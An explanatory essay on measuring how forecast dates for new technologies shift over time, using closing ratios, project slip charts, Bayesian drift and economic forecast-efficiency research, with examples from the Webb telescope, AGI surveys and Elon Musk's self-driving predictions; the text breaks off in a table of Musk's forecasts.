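# Revisions of forecast dates as an early signal of technological acceleration

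## How a moving forecast date is measured, and what it can show

Forecasts of new technology often come as dates. An expert, a panel or a company names the year in which a fusion power plant will run or a car will drive itself anywhere, and some years later somebody asks again. The year that a forecaster names at a given moment is the *forecast date*. Many forecasters give probabilities instead of a single year, and the usual figure is then the *median date*, the date by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of having happened. These dates change from one forecast to the next. A move to an earlier date sometimes means that experts have seen progress speed up, and people who follow a technology naturally read it that way, but it can also have other causes. To tell the difference, we need a way to measure the change and some idea of what else can cause it.

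Suppose that in 2020 an expert says 2040, and in 2025 the same expert says 2036. The *revision*, meaning the change in her forecast date, is four years towards the present. But five years have also gone by. Her *remaining wait* (the forecast date minus the date on which she made the forecast) was 20 years in 2020 and is 11 years in 2025, so it shrank by nine years while five passed. Divide the one by the other and you get 9/5 = 1.8. Call this number the *closing ratio*:

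closing ratio = (earlier wait − later wait) / elapsed time = 1 − revision / elapsed time

The revision is positive when the date moves later and negative when it moves earlier, so here the second form gives 1 − (−4/5) = 1.8. The 1 accounts for the passage of time, since a forecaster who never changes her date still gets one year closer to it every year. Any difference from 1 is due to revision.

Had she given some other answer in 2025, starting from the same 2040, the ratio would have come out like this:

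| Answer in 2025 | Remaining wait | Closing ratio | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 11 years | 1.8 | The date came closer |
| 2040 | 15 years | 1 | The date stood still |
| 2043 | 18 years | 0.4 | The wait shrank, but the date receded |
| 2045 | 20 years | 0 | The milestone is as far off as before |
| 2050 | 25 years | −1 | The wait grew |

Ratios between 0 and 1 are easy to misread because the forecast date moves later even as the predicted wait gets shorter. If an expert said "20 years" in 2020 and "18 years" in 2025, her date moved from 2040 to 2043. A ratio of 0 means the predicted wait stays the same however much time passes, so the technology is always N years away.

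The James Webb Space Telescope, the successor to Hubble, provides real examples of most of these values. Its planned launch date moved repeatedly, and Explain xkcd's *2014*, a wiki page about a webcomic on the delays (2014 is the comic's number), lists the plans year by year. In 2002, 2003, 2005 and 2006, the planned launch was always eight years away, a closing ratio of 0. From 2006 to 2008 the date stayed at 2014, a ratio of 1. Between 2010 and 2011 it moved from 2015 or 2016 to 2018, so the wait grew by a year or two in one year, a ratio of about −1.5. Elon Musk has repeatedly claimed since 2015 that full self-driving is a year or two away, which also gives a ratio near 0. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites this claim as a forecasting mistake to avoid.

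Over a long record, the closing ratio is the average of the ratios for the shorter stretches, weighted by their length, so a stretch when the remaining wait didn't shrink can offset one when it shrank quickly. Once the milestone arrives, the remaining wait is zero, so the overall ratio is the first predicted wait divided by the actual wait. In 1997 the plan was to launch Webb in ten years. It took 24, so the ratio is 10/24, or 0.42. For a finished record, the overall ratio therefore measures only how wrong the first forecast was. An early signal would have to show up in the shorter stretches.

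Short gaps between forecasts make the closing ratio volatile. A forecaster who moves her date one year closer has a ratio of 1.1 if ten years have passed since her last forecast and 5 if only three months have. Imprecise dating of the forecasts can also distort the ratio. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tracks individual forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people). To keep the picture readable, the post assigns every forecast to one of four moments, so a forecast from August 2025 may appear under "late 2025". This is fine for showing the general direction, but it could greatly change a closing ratio calculated over half a year.

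### The project manager's version

Project managers have long charted changes in forecast dates, using what they call *slip charts* or *milestone trend analysis*. Slip charts have a background in aerospace, according to *Slip Chart–Inspired Project Schedule Diagramming* (2016), which cites a 1973 article by D. G. Brooke on using them to review research projects.

The Tasmanian Government's *Developing a Milestone History Monitor* (2008) describes how to chart changes in a project's planned dates. At regular reviews, the manager re-estimates when each milestone will be done and plots that date on the vertical axis against the review date on the horizontal axis. The manager joins the points for each milestone until the line meets the diagonal where the two dates are equal, which means the milestone is complete. In the fact sheet's example, a manager reviewing a project on 1 January 2008 expects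 to complete a tender on 8 April. The expected date is 10 April at the February review, 22 April at the March review and 18 April at the review on 1 April. The team finishes on 14 April. Between the first and last of those reviews, the date slipped ten days in 91, a closing ratio of 0.89. In March alone it came four days closer in 31, a ratio of 1.13. Someone who looked only at March would think the project was running ahead, although it had only recovered part of an earlier slip.

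The slope of the line is the revision divided by the elapsed time, so the closing ratio is 1 minus the slope. *Diagonal vs Vertical Y-Axis Wigglecharts*, a guide to one software version of the chart, gives the matching rules: a line parallel to the diagonal (slope 1) means the project slips a week every week, a steeper line means it slips faster than that, and a negative slope means the schedule is "pulling-in". Project Open's *Portlet* (2020) has an example of the steep kind. On 22 October the plan for one phase was to finish on 5 November, and on 22 December the plan was 4 February. A wait of 14 days had become one of 44, for a ratio of about −0.5. (It pays to check the axes before reading any slope. Oracle's *Milestones Slip Chart* puts the estimated finish date along the top and the reporting date up the side.)

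A falling line, which means the forecast date has moved closer, "usually indicates a schedule buffer or very conservative planning", according to *What is a Milestone Trend Analysis?*, an explainer from the German software firm microTOOL. This explanation does not involve faster work. A flat line can mean that the plan is sound and the team is following it, but it can also mean that nobody has updated the date, so microTOOL advises managers to ask questions when a date has not changed for three reporting periods. The Tasmanian Government describes projects whose dates stay the same because no one is replanning. It also describes a typical shape for very innovative projects, which often start with over-optimistic plans and settle down after a while. If new technologies behave like new projects, we should expect a run of early ratios below 1 anyway, so such a run is weak evidence that the work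 itself has slowed.

### Following the line to the diagonal

People may be inclined to extend a sloping line into the future. Oracle's *Milestone Trend Analysis Section* (2025) gives the chart's purpose as forecasting finish dates from past data, and Project Open suggests that several past jumps may mean more will follow. If the closing ratio stays constant and above 0, the time until the line meets the diagonal is the remaining wait divided by the ratio. If the ratio stays at 0 or below, the line never meets the diagonal. The invented expert has 11 years left in 2025 and a ratio of 1.8, so her extended line meets the diagonal after about six years, in 2031, which is five years before the date she herself gives.

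In July 2018, the xkcd comic *JWST Delays* extrapolated the Webb telescope's launch date from its past delays. It fitted a line to two decades of planned launch dates, with a slope of roughly two thirds (a closing ratio of roughly one third), and extended it to the diagonal, where the planned date equals the current date, in "late 2026". The official launch date was then 30 March 2021. Webb launched on 25 December 2021, so the official date was nine months too early and the extrapolation was about five years too late. The extrapolation missed because the schedule had been slipping by about eight months a year but slipped by only two and a half months a year from mid-2018 to launch. Explain xkcd's explanation is that near the end of such a project, research and unknowns give way to engineering and exact measurement.

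Someone may have made a similar plot for Hubble. A reader commenting under NASA Watch's *Two ways of looking at Webb Space Telescope delays* remembered one on an office door in the Berkeley astronomy department, shortly before Hubble's launch. The straight line gave a launch date much later than the advertised one, and a quadratic curve through the same points never reached launch. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with the arithmetic, because when the line runs nearly parallel to the diagonal, a small change in the fit moves the crossing point a lot. Another reader, on the Explain xkcd page, listed eight forecasts, made between 2006 and 2017, of when Berlin's new airport would open. A least-squares line through them meets the diagonal in 2056. A third reader objected that the last entry should have been 2020, the date announced in December 2017, instead of the 2022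 that had circulated earlier that year. With that change, the line meets the diagonal in 2028.

A chart can't settle whether recent data should weigh more than old data in such a trend or, if so, whether the weights should be linear or exponential. ENR's *Help Wanted*, a piece in a construction trade magazine, raises both questions. At a 2024 defence conference, Chehroudi presented an alternative to drawing lines. At each review, a model estimates the probability that a supplier will miss each possible delivery date, and the forecast is the date at which that probability is 50%, which makes it a median date. In the case Chehroudi showed, the forecast was close to the actual date more than two years before delivery, but this is weak evidence because it is a single case picked by the person presenting the method.

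Extending the line is therefore a poor way to predict when the technology will arrive. The slope is still a fair description of how opinion has moved so far, but it is harder to establish why opinion moved.

### Faster than expected is not the same as accelerating

When an expert moves her forecast date closer, she has learned something more favourable than she expected. This does not by itself show that progress is accelerating, because acceleration means an increase in speed, and an expert can be pleasantly surprised even when the speed has not changed.

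Suppose a technology needs 100 units of work, work starts in 2020, and a forecaster expects progress of 5 units a year. She therefore forecasts completion in 2040. By 2025 the team has done 25 units, as planned, but the speed then rises unexpectedly to 7.5 units a year. The remaining 75 units will take ten years at that speed, so she moves her date to 2035. The expected wait has fallen from 20 years to ten over five years, so the closing ratio is 2.

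Suppose instead that the speed stays at 5 units a year, but in 2025 somebody discovers that the job needs only 75 units in total. With 25 done, 50 remain, which will again take ten years. The date moves to 2035 and the ratio is 2, but only because the job is smaller than people thought; the work has not accelerated.

Or the speed may have been steady all along, and her estimate of it was wrong. If the team has done 6⅔ units a year since the start, by 2025 it has done a third of the work and needs ten more years to finish the rest. The date moves to 2035 in this case too.

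If the forecaster knows in 2020 that the speed will rise from 5 to 7.5 units a year in 2025, she forecasts 2035 from the start and has no reason to change the date in 2025. The closing ratio is then 1, even though the technology accelerated. If she instead expects the speed to triple to 15 units a year in 2025, she starts with a forecast of 2030. When the speed rises only to 7.5, she has to move the date back to 2035. Her wait is ten years in both 2020 and 2025, so the closing ratio is 0, the same as for a technology that never gets any closer, although the speed rose by half.

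| What happens in 2025 | Date given in 2020 | Date given in 2025 | Closing ratio | Does the speed rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed rises to 7.5, unforeseen | 2040 | 2035 | 2 | Yes |
| Only 75 units turn out to be needed | 2040 | 2035 | 2 | No |
| Speed turns out to have been 6⅔ all along | 2040 | 2035 | 2 | No |
| Speed rises to 7.5, as foreseen | 2035 | 2035 | 1 | Yes |
| Speed rises to 7.5, forecaster expected 15 | 2030 | 2035 | 0 | Yes |

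So the closing ratio measures surprise, and whether surprise indicates acceleration depends on what the forecaster had already allowed for. Project managers also conflate the two. On its blog, the software firm Planview describes a project that is 30% off track at its third milestone and 20% off at its sixth, and concludes both that the first projections were wrong and that progress is speeding up. Both conclusions may be true, but each needs its own evidence.

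Asking the forecaster again is of limited help in distinguishing a higher speed from a smaller job, because once she has taken in either one, she expects it to last and her ratio returns to 1. The ratio stays above 1 over several askings only if good surprises keep coming or if she is slow to take in old news, and both produce much the same pattern.

A direct count of the work, which software teams often have, would separate the cases. In Thoughtworks' *How we forecast Mingle Plus*, the team estimates its average speed from completed work, then simulates three scenarios for how the amount of work might change, which keeps speed and amount separate. In *Calculating Completion*, Weaver (2023) calls projecting a real project's completion date "a subjective guess", even with a chart of the work remaining. A technology that nobody has built before has no agreed list of tasks, and experts are unsure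 how much work it will take in total. Partial counts may exist, such as a performance record or a falling estimate of the hardware needed. A closer forecast date is much better evidence of acceleration when one of these has also begun to change faster than before.

### Other reasons for a date to move

All of the above assumes that one forecaster answers one question twice. Published series of forecasts often break that assumption, and then the date can move although nobody has learned anything about the technology:

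- The respondents change. As the LessWrong post on AGI timelines points out, an aggregate can shift entirely because different people are answering.
- The wording changes. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, asking about "all tasks" or "all occupations" moved the 50% date from 2047 to 2116, by the account in *Futures of Intelligence* (2026).
- The definition of the milestone changes. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counts 19 surveys on human-level AI since 1972, with definitions that varied from one to the next.
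- The model changes, as when a forecaster who calculates her date repairs an error in the calculation or swaps one assumption for another.
- The summary statistic changes. Three experts who say 2030, 2040 and 2100 have a median of 2040 and a mean of about 2057.

A reader who checks how each forecast was made can at least see such changes. Other influences are harder to spot, and tables of ratios show none of them. A date moves later merely because the milestone hasn't happened yet, forecasters may be optimistic or have something to sell, and whoever compiles old predictions may quote the memorable ones. The Tasmanian Government similarly warns that its own chart leaves out any change in cost, quality or resources behind a new date.

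### Why the signal is still worth reading

Revisions are appealing as a signal because they come early. Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 until 2040 is near, but a change of date is visible on the day the forecaster makes it. Project auditors value schedule updates for the same reason. According to *Baseline Analysis*, from the US Government Accountability Office, careful monitoring lets managers see quickly when forecast completion dates differ from the original plan.

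A forecast date also reflects knowledge that is hard to get in any other way. People working in a field know which approaches have failed without publicity, which obstacles turned out to be easier to overcome than expected, and how far a promising result is from a working product. Little of this appears in public data series. *Forecasting AI Progress* argues for surveying researchers because some aspects of AI progress are difficult to quantify and a survey can draw on the judgement of many people who know the subject.

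It is reasonable to doubt that experts can foresee technical progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and acknowledges that progress in a field that depends on scientific breakthroughs may seem even harder to predict. It gives two reasons for optimism. Long-run progress in areas such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, and pooled forecasts can be much more accurate than those of a forecaster picked at random. Both are reasons to place some trust in the date a pooled forecast gives, but they support trusting changes in that date only if similar people answered the same question each time.

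That condition considerably reduces the evidence, since a date given only once has no closing ratio. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which charts how AI forecasters' dates have changed, notes that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and that those who do generally don't update them.

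## How forecast dates should move if forecasters reason well, and how they do move

A forecaster who hears no news about a technology still learns, as the years pass, that it hasn't arrived yet. If she thought it might come early, she must now rule out those early years, which moves her median date later. This shift is *no-news drift*. A date that stays fixed (a closing ratio of 1) is therefore often the wrong standard for a forecaster who has met no surprises. The right standard depends on how she initially spread her probability over the years.

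### The date when nothing happens

The invented expert of the previous section gave a median date of 2040 in 2020. Very different beliefs can lie behind that date.

She may think that a breakthrough has the same chance of coming each year, about 3.4%, as long as it hasn't come already. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. The chance of still waiting after t years is then 0.966^t, which falls to a half at t = 20. If five years pass without the breakthrough, the chance of waiting another t years is 0.966^(5+t) divided by 0.966^5, which is 0.966^t again. Her median wait is still 20 years, so in 2025 her date is 2045. Her date moves one year later with each year that passes, and the closing ratio is 0. Someone who has said "20 years away" for decades may have been reasoning properly, provided that she believed in a constant hazard.

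Suppose a forecaster in 2020 is sure that the technology will arrive by 2060 but has no idea when, so she gives every year in that period the same probability. Her median date is 2040. If the technology hasn't arrived by 2025, she spreads the probability evenly over the 35 years that remain, and her median moves to mid-2042. Her median wait has fallen from 20 years to 17.5, or by 0.5 years for each year that passed.

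A forecaster may also base her date on how long the work has already lasted. Suppose work began in 2000, and she thinks the chance of the whole job taking longer than t years is proportional to 1/t. This belief is heavy-tailed, meaning that very long waits have substantial probability. In 2020, after 20 years of work, the chance that the job takes longer than t years is 20/t, which is a half at t = 40, so her median date is 2040. In 2025 the chance is 25/t, which is a half at t = 50, so her median date is 2050. Her date has moved back ten years in five, a ratio of −1. With this belief, the median remaining wait always equals the time already spent.

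The drift can also be tiny. If her belief is a bell curve centered on 2040 with a standard deviation of five years, she gave almost no probability to the years before 2025, so ruling them out moves her median later by about three days. The drift is larger in later years, with her median moving to 2041 if the milestone is still missing in 2035 and to mid-2043 if it is still missing in 2040.

| Belief in 2020 (median 2040) | Median in 2025 if nothing has happened | Closing ratio |
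|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around 2040 | 2040 | 1 |
| Equal chance in every year to 2060 | Mid-2042 | 0.5 |
| Constant hazard of 3.4% a year | 2045 | 0 |
| Chance of a longer job proportional to 1/t | 2050 | −1 |

One formula covers all of these cases. Let f(x) be the probability per year that she gives to arrival around the date x. While nothing happens,

closing ratio = 1 − f(today) / (2 × f(median date))

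The median splits the remaining probability in half. Each day without an arrival removes some probability from before the median, so the median must move later until half that amount has shifted from after it to before it. Under the equal-chance belief, the probability density f is the same today as at the median date, so the median moves 0.5 days per day. Under a constant hazard, f has halved by the median date, and the median moves one day per day. Under the 1/t belief, f has fallen to a quarter, and the median moves two days per day. The drift is therefore strong when arrival today seems at least as likely as arrival around the median date, and weak when today seems far too soon.

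Readers rarely know f, but if a forecaster gave probabilities for several dates, they can work out the no-news date from her old forecast. Let p be the probability she originally gave to the milestone arriving before she was asked again. If it hasn't arrived by then and there is no other news, her new median should be the date by which she originally gave a probability of (1 + p)/2. Suppose that in 2020 she gave 10% by 2025, 50% by 2040 and 55% by 2043. If the milestone hasn't arrived by 2025 and there is no other news, her median should then be 2043. If she says 2040 again, something has made her expect the milestone about three years sooner than her old forecast implied, although her stated date hasn't moved.

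An unmoved date can therefore be mild evidence that progress is faster than she expected. The evidence is only mild because few people redo this arithmetic, or revisit their dates at all. The calculation also assumes that she learned nothing in the five years except that the technology had not arrived. If she had expected working prototypes by 2025 and there are none, her date should move back further than the drift alone implies.

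### A predictable direction and an unpredictable average

A forecaster can reason well in 2020 and still know that she will probably give a later date in 2025. She need not give that later date in 2020, because the technology might arrive by 2025 instead. That outcome is less likely, but it would move her forecast much further in the opposite direction.

In the constant-hazard example, the forecaster in 2020 gives a 50% probability to arrival by 2040. There is a 96.6% chance that the next year passes without a breakthrough, which lowers her probability to 48.2%, and a 3.4% chance that the breakthrough comes, which raises it to 100%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 50%, the same as her current probability. A quantity whose expected future value equals its present value is called a *martingale*. A sound forecaster's probabilities must be martingales, because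 otherwise she would be leaving out something she already knows.

The rule fixes the average revision but not which direction is more likely, so many small decreases can balance one rare large increase. It also limits how much a forecaster can expect her probability to rise, because the chance that it will ever grow k-fold is at most one in k. If she gives 10% to arrival by 2030, she should see at most one chance in two of ever giving 20%, and at most one in five of ever giving 50%.

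The rule necessarily holds only for mean forecast dates. Under the constant hazard, the mean date in 2020 is late 2048, well after the median, because the possibility of very long waits raises the mean. There is an 84% chance that the technology will not have arrived by 2025, in which case the mean moves to late 2053, and a 16% chance that it will have arrived, on average around mid-2022. The weighted average is again late 2048. The same calculation for the median, with 2045 in place of late 2053, gives 2041, about a year later than the forecaster's original 2040, so her median moves later on average. Forecasters still have good reason to use medians, because the 1/t belief has an infinite mean and anyone who gives some probability to "never" has no mean date.

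Lopsided beliefs can also make forecast dates move earlier most of the time. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gives the obvious method for developing a technology an 80% chance of working. The technology will take 15 years if the method works and 40 if it doesn't, and five years of experiments will show which. The mean date is 2040. In 2025 there is an 80% chance that it moves to 2035, a closing ratio of 2, and a 20% chance that it moves to 2060, a ratio of −3. The average ratio is exactly 1. Yet the date moves earlier in four cases out of five, even though progress has only taken the course the forecaster thought most likely.

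### The quarrel over steady updating

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, sees beliefs that move steadily in one direction as a sign of poor reasoning. He thinks most people spend years moving towards a conclusion that a better reasoner would have reached at the start, while the better reasoner's beliefs move at random. He was thinking partly of the AI forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus, where the crowd's answers kept moving the same way.

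Gregory Lewis replied that sound reasoning requires only that today's forecast be the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, not that it follow a random walk with equal chances of going up and down. On any question with a deadline, such as whether a head of state will die by a certain date, the forecast slides down gradually, with a small chance of a jump. Even without a deadline, a forecaster who leans towards one outcome should expect most of the coming evidence to favour it. A candidate's chances may go from 60% to 63% after good news and to 54% after bad, which still averages 60% if good news is twice as likely. After a run of good news, the forecasts will seem to have crept towards the truth, though each was justified by the evidence at the time.

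Lewis also warns against admiring forecasters whose views the crowd later adopts. For example, a crowd might say 90% on each of ten questions and be well calibrated, with nine of the events happening. A bolder forecaster who says 99% each time would see the crowd move toward her view on nine questions. She would still score worse than the crowd, 0.196 against 0.180, on a standard measure based on squared errors, where lower is better, because it penalizes her one miss so heavily.

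Lewis's argument shows that one-way movement doesn't prove poor reasoning, but it doesn't show that any particular crowd reasons well. Forecasters who are slow to take in evidence produce this pattern more often than sound ones do, so the pattern is still weak evidence of slow updating. Checking calibration over many questions can tell the two apart. If a forecaster's later answers are consistently underconfident (events she gives an 80% chance happen 95% of the time, say), she is slow to take in evidence. This check is hard for technologies because few milestones resolve in any one decade.

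People also disagree about the advice to "just update all the way", which tells anyone whose belief has risen gradually for years to notice the trend and jump to its end. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a LessWrong post, gives arguments on both sides. Its example of a gradual rise that is reasonable is someone who thinks that either an AI catastrophe will happen or somebody will eventually find a way to prevent it. Her probability of catastrophe rises slightly each year without a solution, but a convincing solution would cut it sharply, so she would be wrong to jump to the end of the trend. The advice is sound, however, when a belief rests on one specific obstacle and that obstacle is removed. An expert who forecasts 2060 only because she thinks nobody can make a certain material has no reason to move first to 2055 and then to 2050 once somebody has made it.

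A commenter under the post suggests that the trend may already have gone too far. Suppose people come across the same technical evidence at different times, and each announces a change of mind. A listener who can't judge the evidence herself moves a little with every announcement, so she counts the same evidence repeatedly and may need to move part of the way back. Expert forecasts can have this problem too, because experts read one another. If ten of them bring their dates forward after the same laboratory result, and each then moves again on seeing the other nine, the panel's date can overshoot without any new result.

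Another commenter's forecasts show that a series of revisions in one direction can have different causes. His median date for advanced AI moved from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035, and most of his large changes were toward earlier dates. Several followed new language models. But one of the biggest came when he stopped taking his dates from researchers and Metaculus and formed his own view. That was a change of method, so it is not evidence about the speed of progress.

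### Slow revisions in economic forecasts

Professional forecasters predict the same quarter's inflation or growth several times before it comes, so economists have far longer records of repeated forecasts than anyone has for new technologies. Repeated forecasts of a single event are called *fixed-event forecasts*, and they include repeated forecasts of when a technology will arrive. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1985) argued that the revisions between such forecasts can be a more powerful test of forecasters than the usual comparison of forecasts of different events.

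Nordhaus (1987) called a forecast *weakly efficient* if nobody could improve it by looking at the forecaster's own past forecasts. Her revisions and final errors should then be uncorrelated with her earlier revisions. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests, meaning that an upward revision tended to be followed by another.

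*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 revisions to the forecasts of four major forecasters and to the consensus forecast between 1978 and 1982. The forecasts incorporated news slowly. This pattern fits forecasters who avoid large, sudden changes because these look inconsistent, and there were some signs that forecasters moved towards the consensus.

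Lewis's argument from lopsided beliefs doesn't easily excuse these forecasters. In a long record, rare large reversals cancel the runs of small moves one way, so the correlation is zero. A record misleads only if it is too short to contain its share of reversals, but records of technology dates often are, because they cover only the years before arrival. Under a constant hazard, the median moves one year later every year until the technology arrives. These revisions are perfectly predictable, so a forecaster who had done nothing wrong would fail Nordhaus's test.

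Forecasters do not always revise too slowly. *Testing the efficiency of oil price forecast revisions*, a study covering the COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine, finds that recent oil price forecasters' revisions are mostly unrelated to their earlier ones. Oil forecasters can quickly see when they are behind because the market price changes daily, while people forecasting an arrival date decades away have no such feedback.

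### Averages lag, and individuals often overshoot

The average forecast can adjust slowly even when each forecaster reasons well. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, tested for this by checking whether the latest revision of an average forecast predicts its remaining error. In US data, when the average inflation forecast rose by one point, inflation turned out on average about 1.2 points higher than the new forecast.

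In the working-paper version, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) show how such a lag can arise. If a share λ of forecasters takes in no new information each quarter, the average forecast is a mixture of the fully informed forecast and last quarter's average, and the coefficient equals λ/(1 − λ). Their estimate of 1.23 implies that λ is about 0.55, though the estimate is not very precise (its standard error is 0.50). The same equation follows if all forecasters always pay attention but each sees only a noisy private signal and sensibly gives it partial weight. It also follows if forecasters know the truth but smooth their published numbers to protect their reputations.

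If λ were also 0.55 for forecasts of technology dates, a panel's response to a single piece of news would be spread over many surveys. If a discovery justified moving the panel's average date from 2040 to 2030, the first survey afterwards would give mid-2035, the second 2033 and the third late 2031. Someone watching the series would see what looked like repeated good news, though all the revisions came from one discovery.

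There are reasons to be cautious about extrapolating and jumping straight to 2030. Coibion and Gorodnichenko note that anyone who sees the average forecast can use its last revision to correct it, but they cite an estimate that doing so would have cut the squared error of consensus forecasts by only about 5% between 2007 and 2009. The lag also varies, and it largely disappeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a shock that nobody could miss. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's data also cover forecasts only up to a year ahead. They think that over longer horizons forecasters differ more because of their models of the world than because some have heard news that others haven't, so it is doubtful that the same correction suits dates decades away.

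A single forecaster's forecasts may need the opposite correction. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applies the test to both average and individual forecasts in 22 series from two surveys. The coefficient was positive for the averages in 17 series, which means that they hadn't moved far enough, and negative for individuals in 14, which means that they had moved too far. Growth in nominal GDP is typical, with a coefficient of 0.56 for the average and −0.22 for individuals. Both results can hold if each forecaster overreacts to her own information and doesn't react to information that only others have.

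Suppose the average forecast and a single expert's forecast both move from 2040 to 2036. With the GDP coefficients, the best guess after the average moves is about 2034, two years earlier still. After the expert's forecast moves, it is about 2037, because she has probably gone a little too far. These figures illustrate only the direction of each correction, since coefficients for next year's GDP shouldn't be expected to hold for fusion or AI.

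It is uncertain even whether individuals react too much or too little to news. In the study by Bordalo and colleagues, single forecasters reacted too little to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates. The economist Jeff Fuhrer, using surveys of American consumers and of professionals in the United States and Europe, concludes that individuals in general react too little. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) may reconcile such findings. In an experiment and in betting and financial market data, people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If experts on technology are similar, a stream of minor announcements will move their dates too much, and a real breakthrough will at first move them too little.

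### Comparing movement with certainty

These economic tests require outcomes, or at least many revisions. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) introduces a test that requires only a forecaster's probabilities, not knowledge of the news behind them. It is based on the principle that a forecaster who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting more certain.

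They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability. They measure uncertainty at any moment as π(1 − π), where π is the probability. Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when π is 50%, and zero when the forecaster is sure. The martingale property alone implies that, for a forecaster who reasons well, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

Suppose that a forecaster's probability of a milestone by 2040 rises in four steps from 50% to 90%:

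| Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | – | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Her movement is only 0.04, while her uncertainty has fallen by 0.16, a sign that she takes in news too slowly. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 70%, back to 50%, up to 70% and back again has a movement of 0.16 and no fall in uncertainty. This second forecaster has overreacted each time or forgotten what she knew.

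One series is not enough to support either verdict, because the equality holds only on average. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he commits a gaffe before the election. If three weeks remain and each carries an even chance of a gaffe, his chance of winning starts at 1/8. An observer who reasons well doubles that estimate after each week without a gaffe and drops it to zero at the first gaffe. Total movement is 1/64 if the gaffe comes in the first week, and 21/64 if it comes in the last week or never. Only the average over all possible courses equals the initial uncertainty of 7/64.

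Too little movement in a single series can never prove that a forecaster reasons badly. Suppose the politician's campaign is very long and his daily risk is tiny, so that he starts with a 50% chance. Half the time he wins, and the observer's probability climbs to certainty in steps too small to notice. Yudkowsky finds such a steady climb suspicious, but here the observer has reasoned well. A large amount of movement can be evidence of bad reasoning, but the threshold is high. For a series that starts at 50% and ends in certainty, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a sound forecaster's movement exceeds about 2.07 at most one time in twenty. A swing of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so passing that mark would take 52 of them.

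The test becomes useful with many series. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. On the sports-betting exchange Betfair, price movement nearly matched the fall in uncertainty once the researchers had removed very rapid fluctuations. The excess movement among individuals agrees with Bordalo and colleagues' finding, although the questions and the method are quite different.

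A series of expected values alone can't show whether a forecaster revises too much. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 100%, which gives a fixed scale for judging a swing of 20 points. Dates have no such scale, so whether a ten-year swing is large depends on how uncertain the forecaster was. It may be extreme for someone who is sure of the date to within two years, and trivial for someone whose belief covers two centuries. Augenblick and Rabin show that for any sequence of expected values, however erratic, there is some situation in which a sound forecaster would very probably produce it. To judge the movement of an expected date, we would need to know how much the forecaster's uncertainty narrowed along the way.

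### Keeping a fixed year beside the median

Anyone who follows forecast dates should therefore record the probability of arrival by some fixed year as well as the median date. The fixed-year probability is a martingale. If a forecaster first gave a probability q of arrival by the fixed year, and p of arrival before she was asked again, then without an arrival or other news her new probability for the fixed year should be (q − p)/(1 − p).

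The expert who gave 2040 as her median date in 2020 should, in 2025, have lowered her probability of arrival by 2040 from 50% to 43% under the equal-chance belief, 41% under the constant hazard or 38% under the 1/t belief. Her median date should have moved to between mid-2042 and 2050, depending on the belief. The three probabilities are within six points of one another, so a reader can roughly predict hers without knowing which belief she holds. If she gives 50% again, or 55%, then under any of the three beliefs she has seen evidence that favors earlier arrival.

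As a fixed year approaches without an arrival, the probability of arrival by that year shrinks towards zero and becomes uninformative, so a questioner who starts with 2040 should add 2050 well before 2040 is near. If forecasters publish only a median, readers can't calculate the probability for a fixed year, and a median that moves back a year every year may mean repeated disappointment or no news at all.

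## Self-driving cars: dates renewed every year

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has been forecasting self-driving Teslas for more than a decade, and the date he gives gets about a year later every year. He rarely gives probabilities, so nobody can check how likely he thought success was by a fixed year. But he has made many forecasts, with deadlines so short that almost all have already passed.

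Engineers grade automated driving by levels. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away in certain conditions but must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. Musk rarely names a level, though most of his early forecasts describe something close to Level 5. In the table below, "this year" and "next year" mean December of that year, which gives him the most time.

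| Musk's forecast in | What he expected | Forecast date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | A car you can sleep in until it arrives | 2023 | About 9 years |
| October 2015 | Full autonomy, as far as the technology goes | October 2018 | 36 months |
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | December 2017 | 24 months |
| June 2016 | Complete autonomy, before regulators approve it | June 2018 | 24 months |
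| May 2017 | Sleeping at the wheel | May 2019 | 24 months |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving as a general solution | December 2019 | 13 months |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | December 2020 | 20 months |
| July 2020 | The basic functions of Level 5 | December 2020 | 5 months |
| January 2021 | A car more reliable than a human driver | December 2021 | 11 months |
| April 2022 | Driving at or above human ability | December 2022 | 8 months |
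| May 2023 | Full autonomy | December 2023 | 7 months |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | December 2025 | 14 months |
| April 2025 | Sleeping in your car in many US cities | December 2025 | 8 months |
| January 2026 | Full autonomy in a quarter to half of the US | December 2026 | 11 months |

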